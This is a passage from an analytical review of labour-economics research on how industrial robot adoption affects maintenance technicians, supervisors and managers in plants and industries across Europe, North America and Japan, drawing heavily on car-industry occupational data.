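Maintenance workers are also hard to see in American statistics, for a different reason. *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023) uses official survey data on plants' spending on robots. According to Dillon's summary for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, the study covered about 35,000 plants. Those with robots had more employees, lower earnings per worker and a higher share of production workers.

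The higher share seems to clash with the German results. The US Census Bureau counts maintenance and repair staff as production workers, so they may account for some of the difference. A likelier explanation is that the plants that buy robots already had more manual work. In Germany, simple manual workers made up 34% of staff at plants that later adopted robots and 25% at other plants. Comparing plants with and without robots at a single point in time can't separate the effects of robots from differences that already existed.

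### Adverts that ask for robot skills

Job adverts can be more specific than payroll categories because they describe the work an employer wants done. *Robots and Work* (Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun, 2025) used adverts to compare American factories that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 with non-adopters in the same industry and local labour market. Job adverts rose by about 150% at the adopters and employment by about 15%.

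Adverts rose by 150% and employment by only 15% because adverts measure attempts to hire, while employment measures how many people work at the plant. Suppose a plant has 200 workers and posts 20 adverts a year. If adverts rise by 150%, it posts 50 a year, and if employment rises by 15%, it has 30 more workers. The 30 extra adverts could account for all of those workers in a single year, if each filled a new job. If the plant kept posting 50 adverts a year without growing further, most of the later ones would be for jobs that people had left or vacancies that earlier adverts had failed to fill. Employment is therefore the better measure of whether jobs last.

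The wording of adverts can also change even when plants add no jobs. A plant may advertise for an electrician to replace one who has retired, and mention robots because it has bought some since it last hired. Such an advert is evidence that technicians' work is changing, but not that there is more of it.

A more basic problem is that the study counts a plant as a robot adopter if its job adverts ask for robot skills. This partly determines the result, because the plants most likely to be counted are those that want to hire people to work with robots.

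An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. A hundred plants install robots. Forty advertise for a robot technician and hire one each. The other 60 hire nobody, and either retrain their own electricians or leave the work to the integrator that installed the robots. The plants have hired an average of 0.4 technicians each, but a researcher who identifies adopters from job adverts would see only the 40 that hired and find an average of one. Some of the 60 might also be misclassified as plants without robots and put in the comparison group. Growth adds to the problem, because a plant hiring for all kinds of jobs posts more adverts and so has more chances to mention a robot.

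Adrianto and colleagues also found gains outside the part of the plant that uses robots, and at other plants belonging to the same firm. The definition of an adopter cannot have produced these gains by itself, because advertising for a packer does not make a plant count as an adopter. Strong demand for the firm's products could have produced them, and most research of this kind has the same weakness.

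The American estimates describe plants that chose to employ their own robot staff, so they probably overstate how many in-house technicians the average new robot brings. They miss factories that hand their robots over to a contractor, which are the clearest case of automation without new technicians on the payroll. For maintenance, these missing plants matter more than the overcounted ones.

### The first machines and the ones that follow

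Whether technical jobs last depends less on a plant's first robots than on what happens when it buys more.

Baksy and colleagues found that British plants grew by around 8% in the years after they adopted their first robot, compared with other plants in the same industry. Plants that adopted their first computer-controlled (CNC) machine tool, which cuts, drills and shapes parts according to a program, grew by about 6% over four years. The share of manufacturing workers on the payroll did not change significantly in either case.

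This result is compatible with the German study's, though the two seem to disagree. If each group in the German table grows at its estimated rate, technicians and engineers rise from 12% of the workforce to slightly more, and the two manual groups together fall from 63% to about 62%. So small a shift would be hard to detect in a survey that sorts workers into a few broad groups, and a British plant could hire an extra technician or two without visibly changing the share of manufacturing workers.

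For CNC machines, Baksy and colleagues could identify plants that added to the machines they already had. These plants grew more than first-time adopters did, and manufacturing workers became a notably smaller share of their staff. The researchers suggest this is because plants with experience of the machines get more out of them and are readier to reorganise work around them. This is the closest test so far of what happens as plants automate further, and it suggests that studies of first robots may miss larger changes in who works at a plant.

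The British plants grew as the share of their workers in manufacturing jobs fell, so the falling share alone does not show that they cut those jobs. Suppose a plant has 100 workers, 70 of whom make things, and it grows to 110. If 71 of them now make things, the share has fallen from 70% to 65%, but the plant has one more manufacturing worker than before. The number would fall only if the share dropped below about 64%.

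It is also unclear whether robots would have the same effect. The survey recorded whether a plant had robots but not how many, so nobody could run this test on them. CNC machines are much more familiar to British production plants, nearly 56% of which had them in 2023, while about 6% had robots. Boustan and others, cited by Baksy and colleagues, argue that CNC machines mainly replace skilled machinists and the people who set up machines, whereas robots tend to replace less skilled workers in assembly, welding and packing. Baksy and colleagues also cite a study of American valve makers, in which CNC tools saved time on setup and inspection as well as on the production run.

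That last point matters for oversight jobs because technicians' work includes setting up and checking machines. Some of the workers whose share fell may have looked after machines as well as feeding them. Or they may all have been operators, while the plant added technicians, designers and salespeople. The British groups are too broad to show which happened.

The definition of an expansion is also loose, since a plant that buys its fifty-first machine counts the same as one that goes from two to ten. Plants that keep buying machines are presumably doing well for other reasons too, and they may hire sales and design staff because of that success. Still, the change in the mix of jobs is a reason not to project the German results forward. A plant that hires an extra technician or two after its first robots may not hire as many with every new batch.

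### Pay in the Netherlands

Wages are another way to look for a shortage of technicians. If robot adopters could not find enough of the technical staff they needed, they would have to offer higher wages.

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, followed 333,000 Dutch workers through tax records from 2009 to 2020. Firms that adopted robots raised output by roughly 15% and employment by 4% compared with similar firms, while labour's share of the firm's income fell by about 5 percentage points. In the baseline estimates, adoption lowered the real wages of workers whose tasks robots can take over ("directly affected" workers) by 5.4% and raised those of all other workers ("indirectly affected" workers) by 3.4%.

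Much of this difference had little to do with robots. A firm that adopts robots may employ an engineer who would earn more than average anywhere, and in a simple comparison her high pay looks like an effect of the robots. Acemoglu and colleagues corrected for this with worker fixed effects, which remove permanent differences between people, so that the estimate depends on how the same worker's pay changes. The loss for directly affected workers shrank to 1% and the gain for the others to 1.5%. On a salary of €40,000, the loss is €400 a year instead of €2,160, and the gain is €600 instead of €1,360. The researchers describe both effects as falling by about half, but on these figures the gain fell by slightly more than half and the loss by about four-fifths.

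They also found that, even before the robots came, adopters employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots can't do. Perhaps firms with good technical staff are more willing to adopt robots. If so, some of the skilled people around robots are a precondition for automation, not a result of it. Headcounts at German plants show no sign of this, since technicians and engineers made up 12% of the workforce at future adopters and 13% elsewhere, but headcounts don't measure how skilled those workers are.

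Acemoglu and colleagues divided Dutch workers into those directly and indirectly affected by robots in three ways: by whether they were blue-collar workers with routine tasks, by whether robots could easily replace their occupation, and by education. A maintenance electrician would probably count as indirectly affected under the first method, because repairs vary too much to be very routine, but might count as directly affected under the split by education. The indirectly affected can also include accountants and managers, so their average pay gain of 1.5% is weak evidence that firms were competing hard for people to maintain robots. It doesn't rule out such competition, because a large raise for a small number of technicians would barely change the average.

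The Dutch study also relies on trade records to identify robot adopters. It counts a firm as an adopter once the firm has imported robots worth more than about €2,500 in total. This is a low threshold, although import values exclude installation and programming, which can bring the full cost of a robot to $50,000 or $100,000. A firm that bought its robot from a Dutch dealer can be misclassified as a non-adopter, and the dealer as an adopter. Acemoglu and colleagues checked that their results hold without firms that re-export robots, but this excludes only some of the resellers. Deng and colleagues cite this problem as one reason to survey plants directly.

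In Denmark, the shift toward technical staff seems clearer. According to Deng and colleagues, Anders Humlum's *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (2021) found that employment rose at firms that adopted robots. Production workers, especially line workers, fared worst, and their share of jobs and of the wage bill fell relative to that of "tech workers". That category is again wider than maintenance, and because the firms were growing, production workers' share could fall even if their number of jobs stayed the same. The pattern was different in Spain where, by the same account, Koch and colleagues found that adopters took on more high-skilled and more low-skilled workers.

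### What anyone has counted as maintenance

Only the American job adverts mention maintenance specifically. Adrianto and colleagues found that employers asked for more maintenance, design and other technical skills in people who work with robots. This is direct evidence of what employers want, but it doesn't measure the number of maintenance jobs, since a plant could meet the demand by giving repair duties to its operators and employing fewer full-time technicians.

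The German estimate for qualified manual workers comes closest to a count of maintenance workers. It suggests an increase, but the group includes many skilled production workers as well as the fitters and electricians who do most repairs. The German gain for technicians and engineers and the Danish shift toward tech workers cover broader technical staff, of whom an unknown share are maintenance technicians. The Dutch and British categories are wider still. It is reasonable to conclude that plants do not shed technical staff when they adopt their first robots, and that they probably add a few. None of the five studies can show how many of those people mainly maintain robots.

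A researcher could use the detailed occupational codes in the German social security records to separate the repair trades from other qualified manual workers and follow them for longer than a year. The sample would have to be bigger, though. One extra hire in a plant with eight maintenance workers is a rise of over 12%, but with only 116 adopters, even a rise of that size could be hard to distinguish from random variation.

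## Supervisors and managers after robots arrive

When robots replace welders, a plant may need less supervision of workers and more supervision of machines, but there is much better data on the people who manage workers. Researchers have measured how many managers a business has, how many workers they supervise and which decisions they make, but the studies in this section don't count machine supervisors separately. The evidence conflicts even for managers. After robots arrived, businesses in Canada had fewer managers and plants in Germany had more.

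### Fewer managers in Canada

*The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021) found that Canadian businesses that invested in robots employed more people in total but fewer managers. The detailed results come from an earlier version of the study, *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020).

Canada makes few robots, so customs records capture most of what its businesses buy. The researchers added up each business's robot imports from 1996 onward, assuming that a robot lasts 12 years, and linked the totals to tax records and a compulsory survey. The tax records gave total employment at 168,729 firms from 2000 to 2015. The survey, which covered 3,981 workplaces from 2001 to 2006, asked employers how many managers and other staff they had. All the findings on managers come from the survey, and only 48 organisations in it adopted robots, according to an undated draft of *The Employment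 Consequences of Robots*. The data also include robots outside factories, such as some that handle laboratory samples for health-care firms.

The analysis uses fixed effects for workplaces, as the Dutch study did for workers. In simplified form, the equation is:

*ln(managers) = β × ln(value of robots) + workplace effect + year effect + controls*

In the equation, doubling the value of a workplace's robots multiplies its number of managers by 2 to the power β. The researchers estimated the equation both for all workplaces and for a matched sample. In the matched sample, robot adopters and non-adopters came from the same industry, province and year and had similar revenue, age, pay and equipment. Matching cut the number of yearly observations from 17,449 to 1,746.

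| | β, all workplaces | β, matched sample | Change in staff if robots double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | −0.080 | −0.073 | −5% |
| All other staff | +0.005 | +0.016 | +0.3% to +1.1% |
| Low-skilled | +0.061 | +0.021 | +1% to +4% |
| Middle-skilled | −0.086 | −0.031 | −2% to −6% |
| High-skilled | +0.016 | +0.018 | +1% |

All ten estimates are statistically significant. If a business with 20 managers and 200 other staff doubled its robots, it would have about one fewer manager and one or two more other staff.

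The effect of a business's first robot is harder to interpret, because the equation uses the logarithm of the dollar value of a business's robots, and zero has no logarithm. Summary statistics in a 2019 draft of *The Employment Consequences of Robots* suggest that the researchers added about a dollar to every business's total. If so, the equation predicts that a business going from no robots to $50,000 worth will have less than half as many managers as it otherwise would.

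The fall is nearly as large in the raw numbers. By 2006, workplaces that adopted robots had 53% as many managers as in 2001, while other workplaces had 95% as many. Almost all of the fall had happened by 2003. Adopters hired fewer managers and lost more of the ones they had, so they did not simply give some managers new job titles.

That is a very large effect for a small amount of equipment, and there are reasons to doubt its size. The typical workplace in the survey had about four managers, so losing two would halve the number. Adopters were probably bigger than that, but there were only 48 of them, so a few drastic reorganisations could account for much of the result. The usual margins of error can also be too narrow when so few businesses adopt. The direction of the effect is more believable. Matching barely changed the estimate for managers, and growth is a less likely explanation here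 than in most studies, because a firm that buys robots because it is expanding should need more managers.

It is less clear that line supervisors lost their jobs. The survey's examples of managers include company presidents, plant managers, production superintendents and heads of departments such as engineering and accounting, but not foremen or team leaders. Statistics Canada also lists supervisors separately from managers in one of its survey guides. Many of the lost jobs may therefore have been at least one level above line supervisors.

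### Bigger teams and fewer decisions

The survey also interviewed employees, who could include line supervisors. It asked whether they supervised others day to day and, if so, how many people reported to them or to their subordinates. The researchers followed the same managers for two years, excluding anyone who was promoted. When the value of an employer's robots doubled, each manager supervised about 0.25 more people on average. On the same reading of the equation as before, a first investment of $50,000 in robots implies an increase of three or four people per manager.

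This measure includes indirect reports, which gives a clue about what changed. A plant manager with four supervisors, each in charge of ten workers, has a total of 44 reports. If the plant removes all four supervisors, the manager has to direct 40 workers personally, but the total falls to 40. If it removes one supervisor and divides that team among the other three, each of them goes from 10 workers to 13 or 14. The Canadian increase looks more like the second case, with fewer supervisors running bigger teams, than the removal of a whole layer.

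Managers also made fewer of the decisions that the survey covered. In 2003 and 2005, these included who normally decided on training and who chose the production technology. Dixon reports that training decisions moved down to ordinary employees, while the choice of technology moved up to owners and corporate headquarters. In each case, doubling the robots made managers about 5 percentage points less likely to be the ones deciding. "Managers" here includes work supervisors and senior managers, so the figures cannot show whether decisions also moved between those two levels.

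The survey did not cover who had the authority to intervene when a robot was running. The power to choose the technology is separate but affects that authority, because whoever buys the robots also chooses their alarms, controls and access levels. If headquarters buys the robots, people on the factory floor may have less say in how they can intervene.

### Why robots might need fewer managers

The researchers' main explanation is that robots' work varies less than people's. A tired welder makes mistakes, and one with a quota may skip steps to meet it. Managers spend much of their time checking for such problems. Robots do not get tired or skip steps to meet a quota, so their output is steadier and managers have less to check.

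Steadier output needs less checking. If a welder spoils one weld in 50, at random, a supervisor who inspects ten welds has only an 18% chance of seeing a bad one, so it takes many inspections to find out how good the welder is. If a robot's arm drifts out of position, every weld is bad and a single inspection can reveal the problem. But the robot will keep making bad welds until somebody checks, so the plant still needs someone who can recognise a bad weld.

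Several results fit this explanation. Businesses that invested in robots placed more importance on improving quality, and Dixon and colleagues found that they measured performance better and used more individual incentive pay. But this evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not measure how much output varied or how managers spent their time.

Better measurement also fits a different explanation. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Robots Are Coming*, Lynn Wu, one of the researchers, points out that technology can produce reports on what the robots did and what material they used, which is work that managers tend to do. In that case, the checking still happens, but software does it. The payroll would look the same under either explanation, but the difference matters for oversight because software that replaces a manager's checks can miss things the manager would have noticed.

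Businesses with more robots also had more low-skilled and high-skilled staff and fewer in between. Low-skilled work is often standardised, so one manager can oversee more people doing it. Highly skilled staff need less checking but more advice, which could make teams larger or smaller. In 2019 the researchers thought changes in the work were probably the main reason for the loss of managers, because software that could do managers' jobs was still new. Their later versions put more weight on variation, although the estimate for managers was still −0.080. By then they had added evidence on performance measurement, but none of their tests separates the two explanations. Checking whether businesses with an unchanged mix of workers also lost managers would help.

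Another possible explanation is delayering, in which companies remove middle managers to save money or speed up decisions. Owners who do this may also be more likely to buy robots. The researchers argue against simple downsizing because it should have left the remaining managers with more decisions to make, but they had fewer. This argument works against simple staff cuts but is weaker against a planned reorganisation, which might well move some decisions up to headquarters and others down to the workers. Controlling for spending on computers, another common reason for reorganising, did not change the result.

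Businesses might have bought robots because they already wanted fewer managers. Dixon found no sign that robot buyers cared more than other businesses about cutting labour costs, and the number of managers in the two groups had not diverged before adoption. This makes that explanation less likely, but the survey question was about labour costs in general, and a business can want fewer managers for other reasons. The study's strongest test for cause and effect used falling robot prices and the kinds of jobs in each industry to predict who would buy robots, but the researchers applied it only to total employment. For managers, they rely on matching, timing and a calculation that hidden differences between businesses would have to matter at least as much as the measured ones to explain the result.

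It seems likely that robots reduced the need for managers in these Canadian businesses, though probably by less than half. There is weaker evidence that steadier output was the reason.

### More managers in Germany

In the German plants that Deng and colleagues studied, by contrast, the number of managers grew. A year after a plant adopted its first robots, it had risen by about 10% relative to plants without robots (95% range about 1% to 22%), slightly more than for technicians and engineers. Managers made up 3% of the workforce, so in a plant of 223 people the gain is less than one manager.

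Some of the increase may have started before the robots arrived. The total number of managers shows no significant earlier trend, but two years before adoption the number aged 55 to 65 was already about 8% higher, relative to the other plants, and the hiring of managers was unusually high. Deng and colleagues suggest that plants need experienced managers to organise the change to robots. That is plausible, and it would mean that part of the increase came from preparing for robots and might not last. Alternatively, plants that were expanding may have hired managers first and bought robots later.

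The Canadian fall began in the first year of adoption, when plants should have most needed extra managers to handle the change. A temporary need for extra managers therefore doesn't seem to explain why the two countries differ, although the German study had a short follow-up and could easily have missed a later fall.

Differences between the samples may explain more. The German sample contains only manufacturing plants, whereas the Canadian one includes hospitals' suppliers, service firms and others. The German data on occupations come from social security records, while the Canadian survey asked employers to count their own managers. A German foreman might appear as a manager, a technician or a skilled worker, depending on the occupation code his employer reports. The two sets of robots were also about ten years apart. None of these differences obviously explains why one estimate shows a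 large fall and the other a rise, and both estimates depend on small numbers of managers in a modest number of workplaces.

Deng and colleagues report that Barth and others (2020) combined data on robot imports by Norwegian manufacturing firms with data on their workers, and found that robots raised the pay premium for managers and for people with a college education. Firms may have wanted more managers, as in Germany, or fewer managers who could each run a larger operation, as in Canada. Higher pay shows that the remaining managers became more valuable to their employers, but not how many there were.

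### Who counts as middle-skilled

A second puzzle is that the number of middle-skilled workers in Canada fell as businesses bought more robots, while the number of technicians and engineers in Germany grew. Middle-skilled jobs require a trade certificate, vocational training or a two-year college degree, so the group includes most people who would maintain a robot.

Much of this conflict could come from the way each study groups workers. The table shows where some typical factory workers would probably fall.

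| | Canadian group | German group |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer with a degree | High-skilled: grew | Technicians and engineers: grew |
| Technician with a two-year diploma | Middle-skilled: shrank | Technicians and engineers: grew |
| Maintenance electrician or fitter | Middle-skilled: shrank | Qualified manual: probably grew |
| Welder with a trade certificate | Middle-skilled: shrank | Simple manual: no clear change |
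| Worker who loads parts | Low-skilled: grew | Simple manual: no clear change |

Engineers are in a growing group in both countries. If they account for most of the German increase, the two studies agree about engineers, and the German figure shows little about technicians. Welders may matter even more, because Canada puts those whose jobs require a certificate in the same group as the electricians who repair welding robots. If a plant with 40 certified welders and 10 maintenance electricians replaces 10 welders with robots and hires 2 more electricians, its middle-skilled workforce falls by 16%, from 50 to 42, even though its maintenance crew grows by 20%.

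Dixon's argument for expecting a fall includes technicians among the middle-skilled workers whom robots can replace, along with machinists and operations staff who follow complex procedures. But the results do not separate technicians from the others, so they cannot show that technicians' jobs were among those lost.

The Canadian estimate for middle-skilled workers is also less secure than it first appears. Matching shrank it by almost two-thirds, from −0.086 to −0.031, but hardly changed the effect for managers. Much of the original fall therefore seems to reflect the types of businesses that bought robots. Even with the smaller figure, doubling the robots goes with about 2% fewer middle-skilled workers.

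Differences in how the researchers measured robots may also help explain why the Canadian and German results differ. The Canadian measure rises with each robot a business imports, while the German study covers only plants getting their first. If early robots create more work for technicians than later ones do, both studies could be right. The British results for CNC machines hint at a similar pattern, but nobody has tested it for robots and technicians. Canadian import records, like the Dutch ones, omit robots bought from domestic dealers, but Dixon reports that the main results hold after checks for such purchases.

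Training may be another reason. Many German production workers have completed a three-year apprenticeship, which Deng and colleagues argue allows them to take on complex tasks early in their careers. A plant with such workers may find it easier to move a fitter from the old machines to the new robots. However, Deng and colleagues compare Germany with the United States, not Canada. According to the 2019 draft, Canadian businesses with more robots provided more professional training and more training in computer hardware, but not more apprenticeships. This fits the idea that Canadian employers were not building up their skilled trades around robots, but it does not explain why those trades would shrink.

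The different groupings could explain the whole conflict only if large gains and losses cancelled out within the German groups. The higher turnover among simple manual workers is some evidence that they did, but neither hiring nor departures rose by a statistically significant amount among qualified manual workers. It remains unknown whether Canadian businesses with robots employed fewer maintenance technicians, or only fewer of the skilled workers whose work the robots took over.

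## What happened across whole industries

Plants and firms that adopt robots usually grow, and some add technical staff. If they grow by taking business from rivals, the industry as a whole may have no more oversight jobs than before.

### Gains at adopters, losses at rivals

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but they employed about a fifth of the sector's workers. Hours worked at the firms that bought robots rose by 10.9% relative to similar firms.

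The researchers then measured how much each firm's sales overlapped with those of robot adopters. A maker of metal parts that sells half its output in a heavily robotised industry faces more competition from adopters than one that sells only where robots are rare. A firm's employment fell by 2.5% when robot adoption among its competitors rose by 10 percentage points.

The losses outweigh the gains because the adopters employ only a fifth of the workers. Once the researchers gave larger firms more weight and allowed for rivals' robots, the adopters' gain shrank to 3.5%, which adds only 0.7% to total employment. Competition reduces total employment by 3.9%, leaving 3.2% fewer jobs overall. The loss is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval around the 2.5% estimate runs from 0.4% to 4.6%. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods create in other industries.

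Spain shows a similar pattern over a longer period. *Robots and firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2019) used a survey of about 1,900 manufacturers a year from 1990 to 2016. Adopters gained about 10% in employment. When robot users' share of an industry's sales rose from zero to half, firms in that industry without robots lost about 10% of their jobs, or 2% for every 10 percentage points, which is close to the French figure. In such an industry, the gains and losses would roughly balance if adopters employed half the workers, and the industry would lose jobs if they employed fewer. Firms without robots were also more likely to close as robots spread.

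In the Netherlands, Acemoglu and colleagues found that hours worked at non-adopting firms fell by 6% when adoption by their competitors rose by one standard deviation. Measured across workers at non-adopting firms, a standard deviation was about 11 percentage points of industry sales. If the standard deviation across firms was similar, the Dutch effect is more than twice the French and Spanish ones for the same rise in competitors' adoption.

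An invented example shows what this could mean for maintenance. Robot adopters in an industry employ 2,000 people and their rivals employ 8,000. In both groups 8% of the workers do maintenance, so the adopters have 160 maintenance workers and the rivals have 640. The adopters expand their maintenance crews by 8%, adding 13 people. The rivals cut all their staff by 4%, losing 26 maintenance workers. A study of only the adopters would correctly report that robots come with more maintenance jobs, but the industry as a whole would have 13 fewer.

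Nobody has measured whether this happens, because the studies of competitors don't separate maintenance workers from everyone else. The Dutch wage data give a small reason to doubt it. When competitors adopted robots, pay fell for workers whose tasks robots can take over but rose for other workers, a broad group that includes many technicians. Acemoglu and colleagues presume that demand for this second group increased across the industry.

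The adopters' own gains may not last, either. In France, Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that adopters' earlier lead in employment gradually disappeared after the first robot arrived. Another French study, by Aghion and others, found that employment rose at adopters, in their industries and in local labour markets. But it counted investment in industrial equipment of all kinds. Bonfiglioli and colleagues think this explains the difference, because much of that equipment helps workers instead of replacing them.

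### The British exception

Baksy and colleagues found the opposite in Britain. When one plant adopted robots or CNC machines, employment at its competitors tended to rise. They also looked for years when the share of an industry's employees working at companies with the technology jumped unusually far. Total employment in the industry rose after these jumps in every version of the analysis, though the increase was not always statistically significant. The trade magazine Drives & Controls (2026) describes the effect after four years as "positive or neutral".

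Low adoption does not explain the difference, because British plants with robots employ more than a quarter of the sector's workers, a slightly larger share than the French adopters had. Growing demand is a more likely explanation. If orders rise across an industry, some plants will buy robots and the rest will hire, so the robots will seem to have helped everyone. The French researchers compared firms in the same main industry that faced different amounts of competition from robot users, so an industry-wide boom should affect both sides of the comparison. A boom can more easily distort a count of jobs at competing plants.

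The other British evidence is divided. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Automation or Globalization?*, compared 352 cities and found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.5 percentage points. Kariel (2021), in *Job Creators or Job Killers?*, found that industries with more robots had higher employment overall, but that robots had directly replaced workers in car making. Both could be right if employment fell most in cities with car plants, though neither result proves that it did.

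In France, Spain and the Netherlands, where the evidence on competition is more direct, a large part of the adopters' growth came at the expense of other firms. The British evidence suggests that this may not happen everywhere.

### American and German regions

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. According to Koch and colleagues, who report an early version of the results, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.37%. Later summaries give figures for the fall in employment ranging from 0.18 to 0.4 points.

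In an area with 100,000 adults, 60,000 of them employed, one more robot per thousand workers means 60 more robots. A fall of 0.2 percentage points in the share of adults with jobs means 200 fewer people employed, or between three and four for each added robot.

The outcome was different in Germany between 1994 and 2014. Dauth and colleagues estimated that each robot displaced roughly two manufacturing jobs, but growth in services kept total local employment from falling, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) specifies that the gains were in business services. Manufacturers mostly kept their existing workers and cut jobs largely by offering fewer openings to young people.

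Some of the German shift could come from factories outsourcing maintenance, since contractors can appear under business services in the statistics. The regional figures can't show how much, and business services also include accountants, cleaners and consultants.

Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito found that falling robot prices in Japan increased both robot use and employment, because the industries that bought robots became more productive and expanded.

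### Why robot density misleads

These regional studies measure automation by robot density, the number of robots per thousand workers. Car making is a good test of that measure because the industry has used more robots for longer than any other.

Krzywdzinski calculated robot density in three countries, counting robots per thousand production and other blue-collar workers. In the United States, it rose from about 100 in the 1990s to 320 in 2018, with hardly any increase after 2009. Germany reached 390 in 2018. Japan peaked at 500 in 2008 and fell to 360 by 2015.

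These figures are based on the assumption that every factory runs two shifts, so two workers share each place beside a robot. In 2018 the American car industry had 128,000 robots and nearly 800,000 blue-collar workers, or about 160 robots per thousand workers. The published figure is 320 because it is per thousand workers on a single shift. A comparison with another industry would be off by a factor of two unless that industry's figure was calculated the same way.

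The larger problem is that robot density can rise without more automation. Most European, American and Japanese car body shops had automated 90% to 100% of their work in the 1990s. Krzywdzinski notes that robot density in the industry has since tripled while the level of automation has stayed about the same. Carmakers bought many of the extra robots because the work had become more complicated. They began to use aluminium and plastics as well as steel, and to join parts with lasers and glue. In some newer cells, one robot holds a part while others work on it or check it.

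Robot density can also rise because employment falls. If a plant with 100 robots and 1,000 workers lays off half its workforce, its robot density doubles without any new robots. Employment in the American car industry fell from more than 1.3 million in 2000 to 660,000 during the financial crisis, so job losses could well have raised robot density in those years.

Robot density does not count machines that are not robots. Ford's 1951 engine line was automatic but had a robot density of zero. According to Jürgens, robots made up only 2.5% of the automation equipment in Volkswagen's ambitious Hall 54, and much of the rest was transfer machines. Krzywdzinski (2026) makes the same point in *Automation and Work Through a Qualitative Lens*, a review of more recent research. Companies use robots mainly for a few jobs such as welding, some assembly and moving goods, so robot counts are a poor guide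 to automation elsewhere, especially in offices.

Robot numbers can fall without a return to manual work, as they did in Japan, where body shops remained highly automated. In the early 2000s Toyota introduced a body line that gripped different models at the same points, so one tool could hold any of up to eight models for welding. Krzywdzinski suggests that simpler equipment like this may explain part of the fall, along with decisions to stop automating some steps, such as materials handling.

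Density is more useful for estimating how much equipment there is to maintain. In 2018 the American and German car industries each had about 2.5 robots for every maintenance worker, and Japan's had nearly four in 2015. Gorle and Clive assumed a much higher ratio for a car plant, ten robots per technician. The industry ratios are probably lower because maintenance workers also look after presses, conveyors, machine tools and everything else in the factory, and because the figures include parts suppliers.

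### Maintenance workers and supervisors in car making

Krzywdzinski's occupational tables are the best long-term record of what happened to these jobs. The table below gives figures for the start and end of each period over which they are reasonably comparable. Each share is a percentage of all production workers, including maintenance workers and supervisors.

| | Maintenance workers | Share | Supervisors | Share |
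|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1999 | 58,800 | 8.7% | 27,500 | 4.1% |
| US, 2007 | 61,900 | 8.4% | 33,900 | 4.6% |
| US, 2018 | 50,400 | 6.9% | 39,700 | 5.4% |
| Japan, 1995 | 28,400 | 4.5% | – | – |
| Japan, 2015 | 27,100 | 4.8% | – | – |
| Germany, 1999 | 19,000 | 4.8% | 11,200 | 2.8% |
| Germany, 2007 | 19,200 | 4.6% | 11,400 | 2.8% |
| Germany, 2013 | 39,100 | 8.5% | 19,200 | 4.1% |
| Germany, 2018 | 43,400 | 9.0% | 19,000 | 3.9% |

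The apparent doubling of German maintenance jobs between 2007 and 2013 comes mostly from changes in how Germany classified industries and occupations. The newer maintenance category includes mechatronics technicians, who repair automated equipment in some plants and operate it in others. Only the changes from 1999 to 2007 and from 2013 to 2018 are meaningful. The number of maintenance jobs barely changed in the first period and grew by 11% in the second, when the production workforce grew by 6%. Their share fell slightly before 2007 in Krzywdzinski's figures, although he describes it as rising throughout.

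The American figures suggest the opposite. The industry had almost the same number of production workers in 2018 as in 2007, but nearly a fifth fewer maintenance workers. This comparison is approximate because job classifications and the sample of employers changed. Most of the loss in maintenance jobs came during the financial crisis, and the industry then rehired maintenance workers more slowly than other production workers. Between 2012 and 2018, maintenance jobs grew by 30%, and production jobs as a whole by 38%.

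Krzywdzinski suggests that better process control and preventive maintenance may have reduced the work, or that production teams took over some of it. Outsourcing could also have contributed. General Motors began connecting its factory equipment to an industrial cloud in 2014, and press reports suggest that it left FANUC, the robot maker, to analyze the data for maintenance. If FANUC's staff decide which robots need repair, the carmaker needs fewer people to find faults, though someone still has to go and fix the robots.

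Japan's low share has a similar explanation. Production workers there do more of the maintenance themselves, so counting maintenance workers misses much of the work. Toyota also trains its regular employees throughout their careers and in effect guarantees them a job, which makes it easier to give them new duties when a machine takes over their old ones.

In the United States, the number of supervisors of production workers rose by 17% between 2007 and 2018, while the number of workers per supervisor fell from about 21 to 17. In Germany, the number of workers per supervisor rose from about 23 in 2013 to 25 in 2018. Line supervision did not disappear in either country, though a simple reading of the Canadian results might suggest that it would.

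Assembly may explain the American increase. It is still mostly manual, and the number of assemblers grew from about 320,000 in 2007 to 377,000 in 2018, when they made up more than half of all production workers. So the most robotised industry in the world kept its line supervisors partly because robots had not taken over the job that employs the most people. If better robots could fit seats and wiring, demand for line supervisors could fall quickly.

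### The people who watch the machines

None of these statistics has a category for machine supervision, but the numbers of machine operators are indirect evidence. Metal processing in car factories has been highly automated for decades, and the people who still work there mainly control the equipment.

American carmakers and suppliers employed 53,200 machine-tool operators in 2007 and 35,700 in 2018. In Japan the number fell from 29,900 in 1995 to 16,900 in 2015. Krzywdzinski thinks the most likely reason is that digital controls let fewer operators run more machines. These declines are the clearest sign in the car industry that automation can reduce the work of overseeing machines, and they came long after machines had taken over most of the cutting and shaping.

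Germany again looks different. The number of plant and machine operators there rose from 37,200 in 2013 to 46,500 in 2018, though some may be former welders whose employers now report them under a broader job title. Japan introduced a new occupation, "machine inspection workers", which covered more than 70,000 people by 2010. It may include quality inspectors as well as operators who feed machines and check the parts, so it is hard to tell whether the total amount of watching fell.

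Jürgens's figures for Volkswagen's Wolfsburg plant are more precise about what people do. The table shows them converted into approximate shares of all jobs in each shop. The columns don't add up to exactly 100%, and the 2015 figures for the body shop cover only the Golf.

| | Body shop, 1978 | Body shop, 2015 | Assembly, 1978 | Assembly, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work on the car | 35% | 20% | 73% | 69% |
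| Feeding and serving machines | 27% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Monitoring and regulating machines | 7% | 24% | 2% | 4% |
| Skilled machine work, such as maintenance | 8% | 20% | 1% | 7% |
| Quality, logistics and other work | 22% | 16% | 24% | 20% |

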